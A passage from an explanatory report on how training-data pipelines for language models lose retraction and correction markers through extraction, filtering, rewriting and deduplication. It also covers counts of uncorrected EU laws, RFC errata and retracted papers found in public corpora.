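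A notice in full sentences on the first page is more likely to survive conversion than a watermark, but it may not stay with the whole paper. Training software cuts long documents into pieces, often of 8,192 tokens. At that size, Freeburg's copy of *Moby-Dick* comes to 35 pieces. If a long retracted report has a notice only on its first page, the model trains on every piece after the first without it. A stamp on every page avoids this problem if the converter can read it.

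Headings are kept more often in text from PDFs than they were in C4. Freeburg found heading symbols in 33 per cent of documents in the PDF portion of the Dolma 3 corpus, though a later count found them in about 21 per cent. Freeburg also ran 50 documents through nine converter setups and found that, on the whole, the converters didn't invent headings. For stories, the five setups that mark structure produced between 1.01 and 1.08 marks per heading in the original, but on 18 technical PDFs from publishers and the Internet Archive they produced between 1.27 and 4.43. These averages can hide some lost headings, and none of the nine setups used a model that reads the page as an image, as newer corpora increasingly do.

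### What quality filters measure

The simplest quality filters are rules about length, repetition and the share of symbols. Others use a model to score each document on qualities such as similarity to good examples or educational value. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, rates educational value from 0 to 5. A retraction changes none of these properties, so a paper whose text stays the same gets the same score after retraction as before.

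Filters are more likely to remove a retraction notice than the paper it retracts, because many notices are only a paragraph or two and filters often discard short pages. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, compared what several pipelines kept from the same crawled pages. Documents with fewer than 100 tokens made up 2.8 per cent of those kept by the rules of RefinedWeb, another large corpus, 4.2 per cent of those kept by FineWeb's rules, and 10.5 per cent of those kept by their own system, which has no length rule. They did not look at retraction notices, but a length rule applies to a notice as it does to any other short page, so it can remove a separate notice and leave the paper in the corpus.

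The rules also drop many pages they are meant to keep. Yu and colleagues used a language model to assess 5,000 pages. Depending on the rule, it classified 31 to 65 per cent of the dropped pages as worth keeping.

### Why builders remove so much

Removing text from training data usually improves a model's benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on differently cleaned versions of the same 18 million web pages and tested them on 22 tasks. In the table, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

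| Treatment of the pages | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text without further filtering | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4's rules | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| FineWeb's rules | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| ReScraper | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

Leaving out ReScraper's extraction step, which removes menus and footers, lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.3 to 22.8, the largest drop from omitting any single step. A builder who kept every word on the page to protect status markers would therefore get a much lower-scoring model.

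C4's rules are harder to defend. Compared with using unfiltered text, filtering with them improved scores only for the smallest model, and by 0.4 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. It made the largest model's scores much worse. The rules left only 5.1 billion tokens, so that model was trained on them about 11 times, and the repetition may have lowered its scores. But FineWeb's rules left hardly any more text, and the largest model scored almost four points higher when trained on it.

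The 22 tasks cover common sense, language understanding, reading comprehension, symbolic problems and general knowledge. They were not designed to test whether a model knows that a paper has been retracted. A team that chooses its pipeline by this score would not notice if the pipeline removed every retraction banner, and might even see a small gain from shorter, cleaner text.

### Language models as cleaners and rewriters

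ReScraper replaces the extractor and the filters with one small language model (0.6 billion parameters). The model receives all the visible text of a page as numbered lines, including the menus and any banner. It first lists the lines to remove as boilerplate. It then keeps the remaining text unchanged, deletes lines or phrases from it, rewrites it, or deletes the whole page.

Yu and colleagues trained ReScraper to imitate three larger or more specialised models. The model it learned editing from followed written rules that list many things to keep, such as articles, authors' names and bibliographies, and many to delete, including menus, share buttons, copyright lines and "item unavailable" notices. Neither list includes notices of retraction, correction or dispute. The instructions also forbid ReScraper from deleting anything not listed for deletion from a page it keeps, which should help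 such a notice survive if it reaches this step.

A retraction banner is more likely to be removed during extraction. The ReScraper model removed a block of lines from the top of 96 per cent of the pages in a test set, and extraction as a whole removed 58 per cent of the tokens. Most of the removed text was surely menus and the like, and the researchers did not count status markers. But sites usually put retraction banners at the top of the page, and ReScraper learned what to remove there from an extractor whose task was to separate main content from everything else.

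Rewriting could remove a marker in less obvious ways. ReScraper rewrites pages that the editing rules would discard but that still contain something educational, such as a useful explanation buried in advertising. These rewritten pages account for about 0.8 billion of the 7.4 billion tokens in its corpus, or roughly a ninth. A properly formatted journal article would seldom qualify for rewriting, but a blog post about the article might, and the rewrite could drop the post's note that the finding is now in doubt.

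RePro, the model that produced the examples used to train ReScraper to rewrite, is instructed to preserve facts, context and reasoning and to add nothing. It processes text in chunks of 7,000 characters, about two pages of print, without access to the rest of the document. If a warning is in the first chunk, RePro paraphrases the second without it. The researchers rejected a training example if RePro's version was empty, contained certain stray phrases, or was less than a fifth or more than three times the length of the original. They applied no other test, so a version that had lost its caveats could pass.

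They did check the finished system's rewrites with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words in two texts. The average was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that the rewrites stay on the subject but weak evidence that they keep caveats, because changing "may have halved the risk" to "halved the risk" in a page of several hundred words would barely affect the score. Besides ReScraper, Yu and colleagues name several projects that have a language model rewrite web pages for training, including Nemotron-CC.

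## How deduplication chooses which copy survives

A status marker that survives extraction and filtering can still disappear when a corpus builder removes duplicates. A crawl often contains many nearly identical versions of an article, including earlier fetches of the same page, mirrors, and copies on authors' websites. Deduplication software groups these and normally keeps one. Under the published rules, the choice depends on crawl date, processing order or chance, and not on whether a copy has a retraction banner.

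Builders have good reasons to deduplicate. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that deduplication made datasets up to 19 per cent smaller without making models worse at predicting text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents the FineWeb corpus, also links deduplication to better model performance and less memorisation of training text.

### Exact matching

The simplest method computes a hash of each document and treats documents with the same hash as copies, so it finds only identical texts. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, this reduced 786 million extracted pages to 111 million different texts.

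A single changed character produces a different hash. An article with a retraction banner and the same article without it therefore count as two documents, and both stay in the corpus.

Exact matching can still break the link to a marker stored elsewhere. If the extractor has already deleted the banner, the publisher's page and an unmarked mirror become the same text, and the surviving record may have only the mirror's address. A builder who later wanted to check the article's status would then have no link to the publisher. *RefinedGAW* avoids this by recording the addresses and dates at which each text appeared and linking to any different texts from the same address.

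### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Most builders also look for nearly identical texts, usually with a method called MinHash. *FOLD* (2026), which proposes a way to deduplicate growing datasets, describes the usual procedure in four steps.

First, the software splits each document into overlapping word sequences, often of five words. "The drug halved the risk of stroke" contains three, which start at "The", "drug" and "halved". The Jaccard similarity of two documents, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either. It is 1 when the documents contain the same sequences and 0 when they share none.

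Calculating s for every pair would take far too long. The data for Olmo 3, an open family of language models, still contained 12.7 billion documents at this stage, which makes about 80 quintillion pairs.

In the second step, the software therefore replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function turns every word sequence into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Across any two documents, every distinct sequence is equally likely to get the smallest number. If both documents contain that sequence, they keep the same number, and otherwise they keep different ones, so their numbers match with probability s. FineWeb's builders repeated this with 112 hash functions, so each signature has 112 numbers.

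In the third step, the software cuts the signature into b bands of r numbers each and looks for documents that agree on a whole band. The chance of this follows from s:

- All r numbers in one band agree with probability s^r.
- At least one number in that band differs with probability 1 − s^r.
- Every one of the b bands contains a difference with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

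FineWeb uses 14 bands of eight hashes, which gives two documents a 56 per cent chance of matching at a similarity of 0.7, 77 per cent at 0.75 and 98.8 per cent at 0.85. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a setting that needs much more computation, with 450 bands of 20 hashes, for which the chance rises from 76 per cent at 0.75 to 99.4 per cent at 0.8.

The fourth step, which some pipelines skip, is to check more closely how similar the documents in each matching pair are. The FineWeb pipeline accepted any pair that matched on a band, while the Olmo 3 pipeline recalculated the similarity to remove false matches.

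### An article with and without its banner

Suppose a publisher puts a 25-word retraction banner above a 1,000-word article. The article alone has 996 five-word sequences. The marked version has 1,021, including all 996 from the article. If no sequence occurs twice,

s = 996 / 1,021 ≈ 0.976.

With FineWeb's setting, each band has a 0.976⁸, or about 0.82, chance of agreeing. The chance that all 14 bands disagree is about 0.18¹⁴, or 4 in 100 billion, so the software will almost certainly treat the two versions as duplicates. Other settings give much the same result. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested sequences of 13 words and nine bands of 13, which would miss the pair about once in 100,000 times.

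Only a very short text is likely to escape. The table applies FineWeb's setting to the same 25-word banner.

| Length of the text without the banner | Similarity of the two versions | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.65 | 36% |
| 100 words | 0.79 | 91% |
| 200 words | 0.89 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 words | 0.976 | Almost 100% |

A notice would have to be very long to stop deduplication from matching a 1,000-word article to its unmarked copies. With a notice of about 430 words, the chance of a match would still be 56 per cent.

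Corrections are even harder to separate. Changing one word in the middle of the article alters only five sequences, which gives a similarity of 991 / 1,001, or 0.99. The French directive that Gracia cites contains an error of about this size, one year instead of two. If a corpus contains both the wrong and corrected versions of such a text, MinHash will group them, and the builder's rule for choosing a survivor determines which number the model is trained on.

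Matches can also form chains. In FineWeb, if documents A and B both match C, all three go into one group even if A and B don't match each other. A version with a long notice can be grouped with the unmarked article because a version with a shorter notice matches both.

### Random, first or newest

The simplest rule is to keep a random member of each group of duplicates. Suppose a crawl contains a marked original and four unmarked mirrors, each with a slightly different footer. A random choice keeps the marked copy one time in five. If the mirrors' extracted texts are identical and the builder has already run exact matching, only one unmarked copy remains and the chance rises to one in two.

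FineWeb's builders chose which copy to keep at random. Random choice is also the default in DataTrove, a widely used toolkit, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese. That corpus adds a weight to each surviving copy so that models can see texts from larger groups more often in training. If the surviving copy is an unmarked mirror, the many discarded copies increase its weight. The Portuguese corpus's version of DataTrove can also keep every copy and only record its group, which a later step could use to pass a marker from one copy to the others.

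*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines several existing corpora, keeps the first of each set of duplicates in a fixed processing order. This makes the outcome repeatable, but whether the marked copy survives depends on which source comes first.

Other builders prefer the newest copy. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that keeps the more recently crawled of two near-duplicates. Fewer than 20 per cent of the pages crawled around 2020 remained after this step. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes an English corpus that was likewise built starting with the latest crawls.

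*Olmo 3* (2025) first removed identical texts from the whole corpus, keeping an arbitrary copy of each. It then ran MinHash with 26 bands of 11 and kept the version with the latest crawl date. The first rule interferes with the second. If a crawler found the same marked text in 2021 and again in 2024, the first pass may have kept the 2021 record. The second pass would then favor an unmarked copy crawled in 2023, even though the marked page was still online in 2024.

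According to Weber and colleagues, RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of over 100 billion documents, favors the newest copy only among exact duplicates, although it is sometimes described as doing so more generally. Their software processed the crawls from April 2023 back to 2014 and flagged any text identical to one it had already processed. Because the copies had the same text, this order affected which date and address were kept, but not whether the text included a banner. For near-duplicates, the corpus provides MinHash signatures, and users decide which copy to keep.

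| Corpus | Where the software compares copies | Which copy stays |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, identical texts | Whole corpus | An arbitrary one |
| *Olmo 3*, near-duplicates | Within each of 32 parts | The most recently crawled |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Within each crawl | A random one |
| Weber and colleagues, identical texts | Whole corpus | The most recently crawled |
| Weber and colleagues, near-duplicates | The user decides | The user decides |
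| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | Across all sources | The first one processed |

### When the newest copy has no marker

Keeping the newest copy works well when all the copies come from the same page. If a crawler visited a journal's website before and after a retraction, the later copy has the retraction banner. The rule also removes outdated warnings, such as a dispute tag that Wikipedia's editors have since taken down.

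A rule that keeps the most recently crawled copy fails when a crawler visits a mirror after the original, because the crawl date shows when the page was fetched, not when the text was last revised. If a crawler fetched *Nature*'s page on the Majorana paper in 2024 and Delft's manuscript, which has no editorial notice, in 2025, and the two texts were similar enough to match, the rule would keep the manuscript.

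| Copies in the group | Random choice keeps the marker | Newest copy has the marker |
|---|---|---|
| One page fetched before and after the notice | 1 time in 2 | Always |
| Marked original and four mirrors, all crawled earlier | 1 time in 5 | Always |
| Marked original and four mirrors, one crawled later | 1 time in 5 | Never |
| Marked original and four mirrors, crawled in random order | 1 time in 5 | 1 time in 5 |

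The last row is probably the fairest comparison for a much-copied article. When the other copies are mirrors, preferring new copies helps only if crawlers revisit the original more often than the mirrors.

FineWeb's builders tried deduplicating the whole corpus from newest to oldest and abandoned the approach. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, they started with the most recent of 96 crawls and compared each older crawl with the ones already processed. This removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the result scored little better than one trained without deduplication. They then trained one model on the tenth of a 2013 crawl that had survived and another on the text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The surviving text included more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because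 few people copy such pages.

FineWeb's builders deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores than deduplicating all the crawls together. As a result, FineWeb can contain different versions of the same page. If it has a journal page from nine crawls before a retraction and three after it, a model trained on all twelve copies is trained on nine that don't mark the retraction and three that do. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, notes that FineWeb still contains many duplicates because of this method. *TiC-LM* (2025), a dataset for studying how models can keep up with new information, also deduplicates only within each month, because its builders did not want later data to affect earlier months.

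### Copies that the software never compares

Dividing a corpus into parts, or shards, has a similar effect. Olmo 3's builders split their 12.7 billion documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each one separately. If the marked original and its four slightly different mirrors go to random shards, an average of 4.7 of the five copies will survive. The marked copy will then very likely stay in the corpus, but so will most of the unmarked ones, and the model may learn from both.

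*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to compare ways of building training sets, measured how much this kind of deduplication misses. The project rebuilt RefinedWeb in 16 shards and later ran MinHash over the whole rebuilt corpus, which marked 45 per cent of the documents for removal. MinHash marked 0 per cent of the documents in the official release of RefinedWeb.

Copies can also survive because they come from different sources. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) points out that builders often deduplicate each source separately, which cannot remove overlap between sources. A Wikipedia download and a web crawl full of Wikipedia mirrors can therefore enter the same corpus without being compared.

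### Deleting the banner as a repeated passage

Some pipelines also look for passages that recur in otherwise different documents. These are often menus or legal notices, but standard retraction banners recur too. C4's builders deleted all but one occurrence of any three-sentence passage. The banner on the medical wiki page described earlier has exactly three sentences. If the wiki used it on 500 pages, C4's rule would leave it on only one of them.

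In the last stage of deduplication for *Olmo 3*, the software searched each of 56 shards for strings of at least 500 bytes, about 80 English words, that occurred more than once in that shard. It then deleted every occurrence, including the first. The medical wiki's banner is too short to be deleted this way, but a longer standard notice could be. Conversely, if a marked article and an unmarked copy both survive MinHash and are in the same shard, the software deletes the text they share from both, leaving little more than the banner.

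Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out how often a passage survives this treatment. Suppose that C copies go to N shards at random and that a copy stays only if it is alone in its shard. Each of the other C − 1 copies avoids that shard with probability 1 − 1/N, so the expected share that survives is

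(1 − 1/N)^(C−1).

With 56 shards, a notice that appears on two pages has a 98 per cent chance of surviving on each. One that appears on 100 pages survives on about 17 of them, and one that appears on 1,000 pages almost certainly disappears from all of them.

Wang and colleagues at Tencent propose a method that counts repetitions across the whole corpus and deletes more copies of a passage the longer and more frequent it is. They inspected samples of repeated text and found that the most frequent passages were mainly templates, menus, licence statements and automatic messages. Long passages were more often complete templates, fixed disclaimers or large copied passages. Models trained on the cleaned text had the best overall scores of the settings they tested. They did not look for retraction notices, but a publisher's standard notice resembles a fixed disclaimer. Changing the date in the notice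 would not protect it from deletion, because the method treats all numbers in ordinary prose as the same.

A marker in the title is safer because the method joins very short pieces of text to whatever follows. "RETRACTED: Quantized Majorana conductance" would therefore be part of a passage that few other pages contain. A one-line banner is also safer if it is short enough for the software to join to the article's first sentence.

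FineWeb's builders also tested rules for deleting repeated lines. The simplest kept one random copy of each line and removed 77.8 per cent of the tokens. All the variants scored worse than leaving the lines in, so the builders used none of them.

### Old Wikipedia text in new models

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) examined which versions of Wikipedia articles an earlier generation of models had mostly learned from. Developers usually state a cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting training data. The researchers defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that best fits the model. It can differ from the stated cutoff by years if the training data contains many old copies.

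The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version, they measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token that actually appears. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. For each month, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the values and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

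A second test used *New York Times* articles, 500 for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. These don't change the way Wikipedia articles do, but new ones keep appearing. For models whose web data ended in early 2020, perplexity began to rise at that point, as it should if the method works.

They then searched the training data itself, nearly 4 trillion tokens. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared them with every monthly version of the article. A document counted as a copy if changing fewer than a fifth of its characters would turn it into one of those versions, and they assigned it to the month it matched best. Because the search stopped at ten documents, it may have missed other copies of popular articles.

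Three models trained on the Pile fitted the March 2020 versions of Wikipedia articles best. The Pile contains a Wikipedia download from that month, which its builders included three times to give it more weight.

FalconRW was trained only on RefinedWeb, which excluded every page from wikipedia.org because its builders planned to add a clean copy of Wikipedia separately. The corpus still contained Wikipedia text from other sites, including two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. The model best fitted versions of Wikipedia from around January 2020, although its web data ran to February 2023. Blocking the original site can therefore worsen the loss of status markers, because it removes the pages that Wikipedia's editors maintain and leaves the mirrors.

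The first RedPajama corpus included a Wikipedia download from March 2023, but over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents that researchers found in the corpus came from versions before 2023, mostly through web crawls. The model trained on it fitted text from mid-2019 best. The corpus's crawl data contained ten identical copies of the article on the actor Adam Sandler, despite a step meant to remove repeated paragraphs.

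Deduplication could also make the effective cutoff earlier. Pythia, one of the Pile models, has a second version trained on a deduplicated Pile, which lacked the extra copies of the March 2020 download but kept older Wikipedia text from web crawls. The second version had an earlier effective cutoff and no longer had a clear best fit in March 2020. This is the study's strongest evidence that deduplication itself matters, because the two versions of Pythia come from the same collection of text.

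Cheng and colleagues got consistent dates from models of different sizes, and from as few as 100 articles. But they chose very frequently edited articles, which probably have more outdated copies than obscure ones. Their measure also shows which wording a model predicts best, not how it would answer a question. They did not compare versions with and without a maintenance template.

### What later studies changed

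In August 2026, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues) applied the Wikipedia test to five newer models. All five had training data up to December 2023, but they best fitted Wikipedia versions from three to five years earlier.

The researchers also tried a simpler test. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" and noted the first year after which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely to come next than "was" or "were". Across 13 models, this year was on average ten months from the end of the training data, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia test.

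| Model | End of training data | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Year from the verb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 2022 |
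| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the gap as an error in estimating when the training data ends. But Cheng and colleagues designed their test to date a single source, and a model can learn recent news while most of its Wikipedia text is old. OLMo 2 7B is the clearest example, since its verb test result is 2024 but it best fits Wikipedia from 2018. The exact months are less reliable, because two Llama models with the same stated cutoff differ by a year and a half. The new study did not count the Wikipedia versions in the newer models' training data, so it doesn't establish that old copies caused the gap.

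*LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models with questions about dated events, also found several partial cutoffs within a single model, some months and others years away from the developer's stated date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of errors in the other direction, where a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. A retraction's date is therefore not enough to determine whether a model's training data included the notice.

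## How many corrected and retracted texts sit unmarked in public datasets

Anyone can search a public dataset for passages that the responsible authority has since corrected. In October 2026, Gracia ran such a search for EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers. For laws and standards, the official correction gives both the wrong wording and the right one, so the search does not depend on anyone's opinion of the text. To Gracia's knowledge, nobody had previously searched training data for either kind of correction or counted the retracted papers in a named training dataset.

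Gracia worked alone and used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to read and compare passages, sort errors by seriousness and judge answers. Other sessions of Claude then repeated a sample of the work, typically 30 cases, and a step passed its control if at least 27 results matched. Six controls failed. Even a passed control is weaker evidence than agreement between two people, because a model can make the same mistake twice. A law student confirmed the legal examples and a few model answers, but no person reviewed the other cases, which Gracia calls the main limit of the study.

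Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study, and so has a commercial interest in the problem being large. But Gracia wrote down the method and a predicted result before each step, reported the predictions that failed, and published all the readings. Timestamps in the Bitcoin blockchain confirm this order for four steps. For three others, the timestamps are 5 to 22 minutes later than the first results, so they can't confirm it.

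### EU laws in a legal dataset

Gracia extracted 5,445 replacements, each with the text before and after, from corrigenda that fix a single language version of an EU act (French, Italian or English). Gracia then used the 3,847 corrections to acts published by the end of 2021 to search EurlexResources, part of a large multilingual corpus for training legal language models. The dataset holds EU acts as first published. Gracia checked three of its files, which contain 337,204 documents, and found no corrigenda among them.

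The dataset contained the relevant act for 2,960 of the corrections. The search could distinguish the erroneous wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 of these, and 1,989 passages (95.5 per cent) still had the error. The share was 95.0 per cent in Italian, 95.4 in French and 98.5 in English. A dataset with original acts and no corrigenda would almost certainly have produced a similar result, so the figure mostly confirms that nobody had added the corrections later.

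Gracia gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 94.6 to 96.3, but this covers only sampling error, not errors in the search rule. The first version of the rule failed its check, with only 24 of 30 cases correct. Gracia then made the rule stricter, and all 30 cases in a new sample were correct. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent.

Many corrigenda fix small errors. Biel and Pytel (2020), in *Corrigenda of EU legislative acts as an indicator of quality assurance failures*, found that the largest group concerned terminology and phraseology. Gracia therefore had Claude classify a random sample of 100 of the 1,989 errors. Of these, 46 were serious, meaning that the correction changed the provision's meaning, the cases it covered (its scope), a number, a reference to another provision or the authority in charge. Scope is the most debatable of these categories,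 and without it only 20 serious errors remain. If the sample is typical, the dataset has about 900 serious errors, or about 400 without scope. Of the 46, 21 were in acts still in force.

Some of the serious errors are only a word or two long. The Italian version of Directive 2014/95/EU, on company reporting, applied a duty to companies with an average headcount "equal to 500", later corrected to more than 500. Read literally, the first version exempts a company with 5,000 employees. Directive 96/9/EC protects people who invest in making a database. Its Italian version referred to "obtaining, verifying and presenting" the contents instead of "obtaining, verifying or presenting" them, which suggests the maker must have invested in all three.

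A dataset builder could avoid most such errors by collecting consolidated texts, which combine an act with its later amendments and corrections. But EUR-Lex's *Consolidation* explains that these texts are only a documentation tool and have no legal effect. A builder who wants the official documents needs both the original act, which still contains the error, and the corrigendum.

### EU laws on the open web

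Gracia next looked for the same kind of error in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, which total 599 million web pages. Gracia tried to measure how widely the errors circulate, but the method failed its control twice, so a simpler census replaced it. For each correction, a program found pages that might contain the erroneous passage, and Claude read up to five of them in random order, stopping if it confirmed one.

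At least 124 of the 1,764 errors (7 per cent) appeared on a page in the corpus, though a further control lowered the number to about 116. Gracia had predicted at least 20 per cent. The observed share was 11.0 per cent for Italian and 2.4 per cent for French.

The 7 per cent is a minimum, because Claude stopped after five pages and the search could miss altered copies. It also measures something different from the 95.5 per cent. Many of the 1,764 passages may not be in FineWeb-2 at all, since few websites reproduce whole directives. Once Claude had found one page with an error, it did not count how many other pages had the error and how many had the correct text.

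For 113 of the 124 errors, the confirmed page was a copy outside the EU's own websites, which a corrigendum does not change.

### Errors in internet standards

Errors in Internet standards stay in the text after publication, and the errata appear in a separate list. The standards' publisher, the RFC Editor, explains the list's labels in its guide *Errata in RFCs*. An erratum is "Verified" if the appropriate people have reviewed it and consider it accurate, and "Technical" if the error affects the content and not just the spelling or layout.

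Gracia searched for 2,321 verified errata in a sample of 147.6 million pages from FineWeb. For 60 of the errata, in 48 standards, the sample contained the uncorrected passage on a page crawled more than a month after someone had reported the error. Thirty-eight of the 60 were technical. The corrected wording appeared on a later page for only two of the 60.

One of the technical errors is in RFC 1534, which lists the "message type" option as number 51 in DHCP, the system that assigns addresses to devices on a network. The correct number is 53, and 51 belongs to a different option. A programmer who relied on the uncorrected text, or on a model that had memorised it, would write software that sends the wrong field.

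The count depends heavily on which date is used. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists the erratum on RFC 3390, which replaces "larger" with "smaller", as reported on 6 January 2016 and verified on 3 April. Counting from the report date, a page crawled that March would be a late copy, although nobody had yet confirmed the error. When Gracia used the date of each erratum's last update instead, only two of the 60 remained, neither of them technical. The main reason is that a migration in 2019 updated many old entries, so this stricter test is probably too strict. The choice of date affects only whether a correction was available when the page was crawled, not whether the wrong text is in the corpus.

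The sample is about 1/150 of the English FineWeb, and the full corpus presumably contains more of these errors. Multiplying the sample's count by 150 would overestimate the total, because a larger sample mostly contains more copies of the same errors. The result would be 9,000, far more than the 2,321 errata in the search.

### Retracted papers in peS2o

For science, Gracia used peS2o, a corpus of about 39 million academic papers. *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) lists fields for each record's text, identifier, source collection, two dates and corpus version, but no field for retractions. About 8.3 million records have the full text of a paper, and the other 30.7 million have just the title and abstract.

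The corpus has a cutoff of 3 January 2023. Gracia searched it for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, so all of these retractions were public when the collection closed. The search matched titles and years and found 12,651 papers. Its control failed, with 25 of 30 matches correct. Gracia kept the rule this time and measured its precision on 150 new matches, of which 145 were right:

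12,651 × 145 / 150 ≈ 12,229.

That is about a third of the retracted papers in the search. In health and biology, the share was 48 per cent.

For 115 of the 145 correct matches, or 79 per cent, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Applying that rate to the whole estimate gives about 9,700 retracted papers without any marker. A separate notice anywhere in peS2o counted as a mention, even though a model would have to connect it with the paper.

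Retracted papers make up only about one in 3,200 of the records, but they are not spread evenly. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) mapped 21 million PubMed abstracts by textual similarity. Retracted papers clustered in a few areas, such as research on cancer drugs and microRNA, which are known targets of companies that sell fraudulent papers. In one small region, 45 of 422 papers had been retracted. A model that learns about such a topic from abstracts is trained on a much higher share of retracted papers than the overall average.

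The same researchers also found that, of the 11,998 papers PubMed flagged as retracted, only 242 (2 per cent) had a word such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in the abstract. PubMed keeps the flag in a separate field, so a corpus builder who takes only the abstracts loses it. The researchers did not check titles, where publishers often put the label, and this may be one reason why Gracia's share of unmarked papers is lower.

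Using the Retraction Watch database, González-Márquez and colleagues found another 3,572 retracted papers on their map that PubMed had not flagged. Some of these retractions may be newer than the team's copy of PubMed, which dates from 2021 and early 2022.

At least one family of language models was trained on peS2o. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists it among the sources of OLMo 2, whose largest version was trained for one and a half passes over its training mix. The successor uses a different collection of academic PDFs, which make up 83.8 million documents and 13.6 per cent of the tokens in its training mix, according to *Olmo 3*. Gracia's count does not cover these PDFs, and a new count would have to allow for stamps and notices that may have survived the conversion to text.

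Retracted findings can also enter a corpus through later papers that rely on them. Gracia wanted to count such papers in peS2o, but its builders had removed almost all the reference lists, so OpenAlex, an open index of research, served as a substitute. Of 397 retracted papers, 212 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Half of the papers had no more than one such citation, while one had 637. Claude could confirm 24 of the citations. None of the citing texts mentioned the retraction, and 15 used the retracted paper's results. Wikipedia is another route. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 of its pages.

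### Other counts

Researchers could run a similar search for withdrawn preprints, using a list that Rao and colleagues compiled with arXiv's help. It includes 6,018 withdrawals for critical errors, about 40 per cent of the total, and many of these concern faulty proofs. In differential geometry, authors had withdrawn 8.0 per cent of papers, compared with 1.3 per cent in machine learning. Training corpora commonly include arXiv papers, and OLMo 2's is one example. But Rao and colleagues did not match their list to any corpus, so it does not show how many withdrawn papers these corpora contain.

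Even after a benchmark has been corrected, it can be unclear which version is the right one. CoNLL-03, a collection of news text, is widely used to test how well software recognises names. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) compared three corrected versions of its English test set, published by different teams in 2019 and 2020. The versions disagreed on some labels, and two of the teams had not tried to repair wrongly divided words. Rueda and colleagues produced a fourth version by settling the disagreements and fixing errors that remained in all three. CoNLL-03 has no authority that decides which version replaces the original, as the EU does for its laws. *CoNLL#* shows how a correction can fail to replace the original, but it does not count the copies of each version in training data.

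| Count | What was found | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gracia, EurlexResources | Passages with the original error | 95.5% | Testable corrections to EU acts |
| Gracia, FineWeb-2 | Errors copied on at least one page | At least 7.0% | Corrections searched for |
| Gracia, FineWeb sample | Errors copied on at least one page | At least 2.6% | Verified errata searched for |
| Gracia, peS2o | Retracted papers, marked or not | 32% | Retracted papers searched for |
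| González-Márquez and colleagues, PubMed | Abstracts without a retraction word | 98% | Papers flagged as retracted |
| Cheng and colleagues, first RedPajama corpus | Wikipedia text from before 2023 | Over 80% | Wikipedia documents found |
| Jahanshahi and Mockus, The Stack v2 | Code with a newer version | 17.3% | All file versions |

The last two rows measure age more than error. An old version of a Wikipedia article may be correct, and a programmer may change a file only to add a feature. The counts of official corrections are smaller, but in each case an authority has declared the text wrong or unreliable. The percentages for official corrections are shares of known corrections, not of the datasets, so 95.5 per cent does not mean nearly all of EurlexResources is faulty.

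### What models answered about the corrected passages

Gracia tested five language models with 59 questions, which Claude wrote using only passages with serious errors. The models were three from the French company Mistral, with 7 to 128 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Gracia asked only about the content of the law, while Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked models directly about the status of papers.

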